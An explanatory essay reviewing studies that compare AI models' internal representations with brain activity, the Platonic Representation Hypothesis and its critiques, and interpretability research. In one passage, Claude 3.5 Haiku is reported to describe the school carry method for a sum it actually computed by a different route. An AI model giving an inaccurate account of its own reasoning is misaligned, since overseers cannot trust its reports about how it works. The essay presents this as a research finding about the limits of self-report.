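Studies disagree on whether post-training raises models' brain scores. Aw and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions raised the scores by 6% on average, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they compared models of the same size. In the Psych-201 experiments, similar training made models slightly worse at predicting people's choices, so post-training can make a model less like people in this respect without lowering its brain score.

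### Thinking of uses for a kite

In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) studied a more active task than listening to a story. They used brain scans of 170 people who were thinking of original uses for everyday objects. One person suggested writing on a kite. In a control task, people named an object's physical properties, such as "rectangular".

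Each person saw only about 23 objects per task, too few to fit a prediction formula. The researchers therefore used representational similarity analysis, which requires no fitting. They measured how different a person's brain activity was for each pair of objects, such as a kite and a brick, did the same for a model's activity, and checked whether the same pairs differed most in both.

Across about 20 models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models matched the brain better, but only in the default mode network, a group of brain regions that is active when people daydream or come up with ideas. The correlation between size and similarity there was 0.55. The relationship didn't appear in the control task or in regions that deal with movement and touch, which makes it more convincing than a rise across all tasks and regions would be.

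However, the link with size was clear only when the models had read the instructions but not yet answered, and it weakened once they had written a response. It also depended on how the researchers summarised a model's activity. The link was clear when they used the last token of the prompt and weaker when they averaged over all the tokens. A correlation of 0.55 means that size accounts for about 30% of the differences between models, so most of those differences had other causes.

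Training seems to affect how closely a model's activity resembles a person's brain activity. Ismayilzada and colleagues compared versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after they had started to respond. The activity of a version trained to be creative resembled that of people who gave creative answers. A version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a negative similarity to those people, meaning that objects with similar activity in their brains tended to have less similar activity in the model. Developers have relied heavily on reasoning training in recent years, so their newest models may be becoming less like people in this respect even as they get larger, but this is a guess based on a few small models.

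### Where larger models don't get closer

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 Mandarin words on ten aspects of meaning, including movement, space, emotion and animacy (how strongly a word suggests a living thing). The higher the researchers ranked a model by size, the more closely its ratings matched people's on every aspect except emotion and animacy.

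The researchers also recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, from one person telling eight stories and 22 people listening to them. They used the word ratings to predict how the listeners' brain activity followed the storyteller's. Overall, all five models' ratings worked about as well as human ratings, but the models and people differed in what each quality contributed to the predictions. Larger models overlapped more with people in these contributions for every quality except emotion and causality. Emotion was the only quality that improved with model size on neither measure.

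Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn what emotional words mean partly from their bodies and from other people, and that text can't fully replace these sources. A human mind with more data would presumably not have this gap, so the result counts mildly against the mechanism claim. But all five models were chat models, and post-training may have affected how they rate emotional words. The companies keep most of the model sizes secret, so the ranking relies on outside estimates. The study also compared the models' ratings, which provide little evidence about their internal activity.

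### Do more accurate vision models see as monkeys do?

Studies of vision have an advantage over studies of language because researchers can record individual neurons in monkeys, whose visual systems are much like ours. Earlier work found that more accurate image-recognition models matched these recordings better, though the improvement levelled off among the most accurate models.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found the opposite. They used recordings of 100 neurons from each of two macaques that looked at 3,200 pictures of objects from eight categories. To compare a monkey with a model, they took two categories, such as cars and planes, and found the direction in the monkey's activity and in the model's that best separated the two categories. This placed each picture on a line from clearly a car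 to clearly a plane, once for the monkey and once for the model. The two sets of positions would correlate if the cars nearest the plane end were the same in both. The decision variable correlation is this correlation, averaged over all the categories and corrected for noise.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys with 43 standard models | 0.29 |
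| Monkeys with 9 models trained to resist adversarial images | 0.27 |
| Monkeys with 13 models trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |

Among the 43 standard models, those that were more accurate on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, matched the monkeys *less* well, with a correlation of −0.70. More training data didn't improve the match. Two monkeys and 200 neurons are a small basis for concluding that better vision models are less like primates, and Qian and colleagues warn against generalising the result to humans.

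A much larger study, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite in people. It compared 594 vision models with fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. More accurate models matched the scans better, with a correlation of 0.53. For 36 language models, which read captions of the photographs, the correlation between performance and brain similarity was 0.89.

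The two studies could both be right. Shen and colleagues compared overall patterns of activity, while Qian and colleagues kept only the information that separates one category from another. A model's overall organisation of pictures might become more like people's, while its ranking of which cars look most like planes still differs from a monkey's. The studies also differ in species and recording method. But Shen and colleagues measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which later work gives a reason to distrust when the models differ in size.

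### One representation of reality?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that sufficiently capable models will represent a scene, such as a dog on a beach, in the same way whether they learn from pictures or words. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of a more fundamental reality. They reasoned that few representations work well for a great many tasks, and that large models are more likely to find them. In their tests, more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

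If the hypothesis is true, and brains also represent this reality, models should become more like brains as they improve. That resemblance would still give only limited support to the mechanism claim. Two accurate maps of Paris look alike because they show the same city, even if one cartographer walked the streets and the other used satellite images. The resemblance might also arise because people took the photographs and wrote the captions used to train the models, which could be converging on what people find worth recording.

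Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can inflate similarity scores. When a model uses thousands of numbers to represent each picture and researchers test only about a thousand pictures, measures such as CKA can show substantial similarity between unrelated systems. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This takes 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck.

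Their correction is to find out what score chance would produce. They shuffle the captions, so that the dog on the beach might end up with a caption about a steam train, and calculate the best match again. After repeating this many times, they take as a threshold the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

(raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the raw score is below the threshold. Suppose a small pair of models and a large pair both have a raw score of 0.50. If the threshold is 0.10 for the small pair and 0.40 for the large one, the calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.17.

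Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairings of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for a simpler measure stayed near 0.85. For each picture, the simpler measure takes the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, then counts how many items are on both lists.

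So more capable models agree more about which things are close to each other, but there is much less evidence that they agree about the overall arrangement. Similarly, two people might agree on which towns are nearest to each town in France and still draw maps of very different shapes. Gröger and colleagues call their version the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say it refines the original rather than refuting it. The language models they tested were released in 2022 and 2023, so newer ones might behave differently.

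In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) try to reconcile the two hypotheses. They point out that the researchers were using tests of different strength. Two models that agree on every distance must also agree on every set of nearest neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. The Platonic hypothesis requires agreement on distances, whereas Huh and colleagues' evidence was about neighbours.

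Shi and colleagues also think the correction can go too far. In one family of language models, calibrating the best match across all layers changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from properties of each model by itself, which suggests that it is weak evidence of whether the models agreed. When they compared only the middle layers or only the last ones, calibration did not reverse the trend. They conclude that overall convergence is still an open question.

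Even the agreement about neighbours depends on the test. In another 2026 study, Koepke and colleagues found that it falls sharply when researchers use many more pictures. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to keeping the number of neighbours fixed as the number of pictures grows. Among a thousand pictures, the ten nearest to a spaniel on a beach may include other kinds of dogs in other outdoor places. Among a million, all ten may be spaniels on beaches, so two models have to agree on much finer details to choose the same ten. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, agreement stayed fairly stable.

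### How a model adds two numbers

Researchers can also trace the steps of a calculation inside a model without comparing it with a brain. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of parts that are easier to interpret, found which parts influenced which others, and then changed the original model's activity to check their findings.

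When Haiku added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One produced a rough total of around 92. The other used only the final digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Haiku's answer. But when asked how it had done the sum, Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

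Haiku probably learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, and separately learned to add because adding helped it predict text. Its account of its method is therefore no evidence that it adds as we do. People also give wrong accounts of their thinking. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

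The model's method differs only partly from how people add. In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who accepted that 2 + 2 = 5 but rejected 2 + 2 = 9. He had lost exact arithmetic but kept a rough sense of quantity, so people also seem to have separate processes for rough and exact arithmetic. Few people, though, would get 95 by combining a rough total with an exact last digit. This evidence covers one small sum in one model, but it is more direct evidence about mechanism than any brain score.

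In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a likeness on a larger scale, a structure in language models that resembles the broadcasting system that global workspace theory describes in the brain. Broadcasting alone would not be very surprising, because each layer of a standard language model adds its results to a shared stream that all later layers can read. To match the theory more closely, the structure would also have to hold only a little information at a time, with different pieces competing to get in.

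Even a close match might have an engineering explanation. Bernard Baars, who proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, took the idea partly from AI programs in which specialised routines shared results on a common "blackboard". Sharing results this way helps coordinate many processes, so a brain and a model could both have a workspace and still use the information quite differently. Whether a workspace would make a model conscious depends on whether the theory is right, which is a separate dispute.

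### Distinctions without names

Anthropic's researchers could trace a calculation only when they could work out what its parts stood for, and their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model's calculations on the rest may have been too complicated. Pierucci and colleagues raised a more radical possibility, that models use distinctions for which people have no concept.

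Their proof that some distinctions have no name uses a type of argument that began with mathematician Georg Cantor. One could in principle put all finite descriptions in a numbered list. But for any numbered list of ways to divide an infinite set of inputs into two groups, one can construct a division that isn't on the list by placing input 1 differently from the first division, input 2 differently from the second, and so on.

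The proof is sound, but a trained model has a finite number of parameters. A printout of them would be a finite description of every distinction the model makes, though nobody could understand it. The practical question is whether a model relies on distinctions that have no description short and clear enough for a person to use, and counting can't settle that.

Image classifiers have learned from patterns that people can't see, although researchers could still locate them pixel by pixel. Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which learned entirely by playing against itself. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and the grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. So a machine can have concepts that experts lack, but experts can learn some of them. Nobody has yet shown that a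 language model depends on a concept that people can't learn.

### Similar activity, different methods

When brains and language models are given the same story, their activity can match even if they process the words in different ways, because both respond to those words. Similarly, a mercury thermometer and a digital one give nearly the same readings all year because both respond to the temperature, although one relies on an expanding liquid and the other on a change in electrical resistance.

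Brain scores can also hide large differences. The prediction formula uses the numbers from the model that help predict a voxel and largely ignores the rest. A model that made every distinction a brain region makes, plus a thousand others, could score as well as a perfect copy of that region. The score therefore can't distinguish a human mind with additions from a very foreign mind that has learned human distinctions among many others. It also isn't evidence for or against the agency claim, because a network could match the brain's response to every word of a story without wanting anything.

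A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information that matches the brain activity. A layer might contain information about the speaker's age that happens to correlate with a voxel's activity, even if no later layer uses it. Lindsey and colleagues addressed this problem by changing the model's activity and checking whether its answer changed. Scientists can seldom do that to a person, but brain injuries are a rough equivalent. Dehaene and Cohen's patient, who had a brain injury, rejected 2 + 2 = 9 but accepted 2 + 2 = 5. If damaging part of a model produced the same pattern, that would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than another high correlation.
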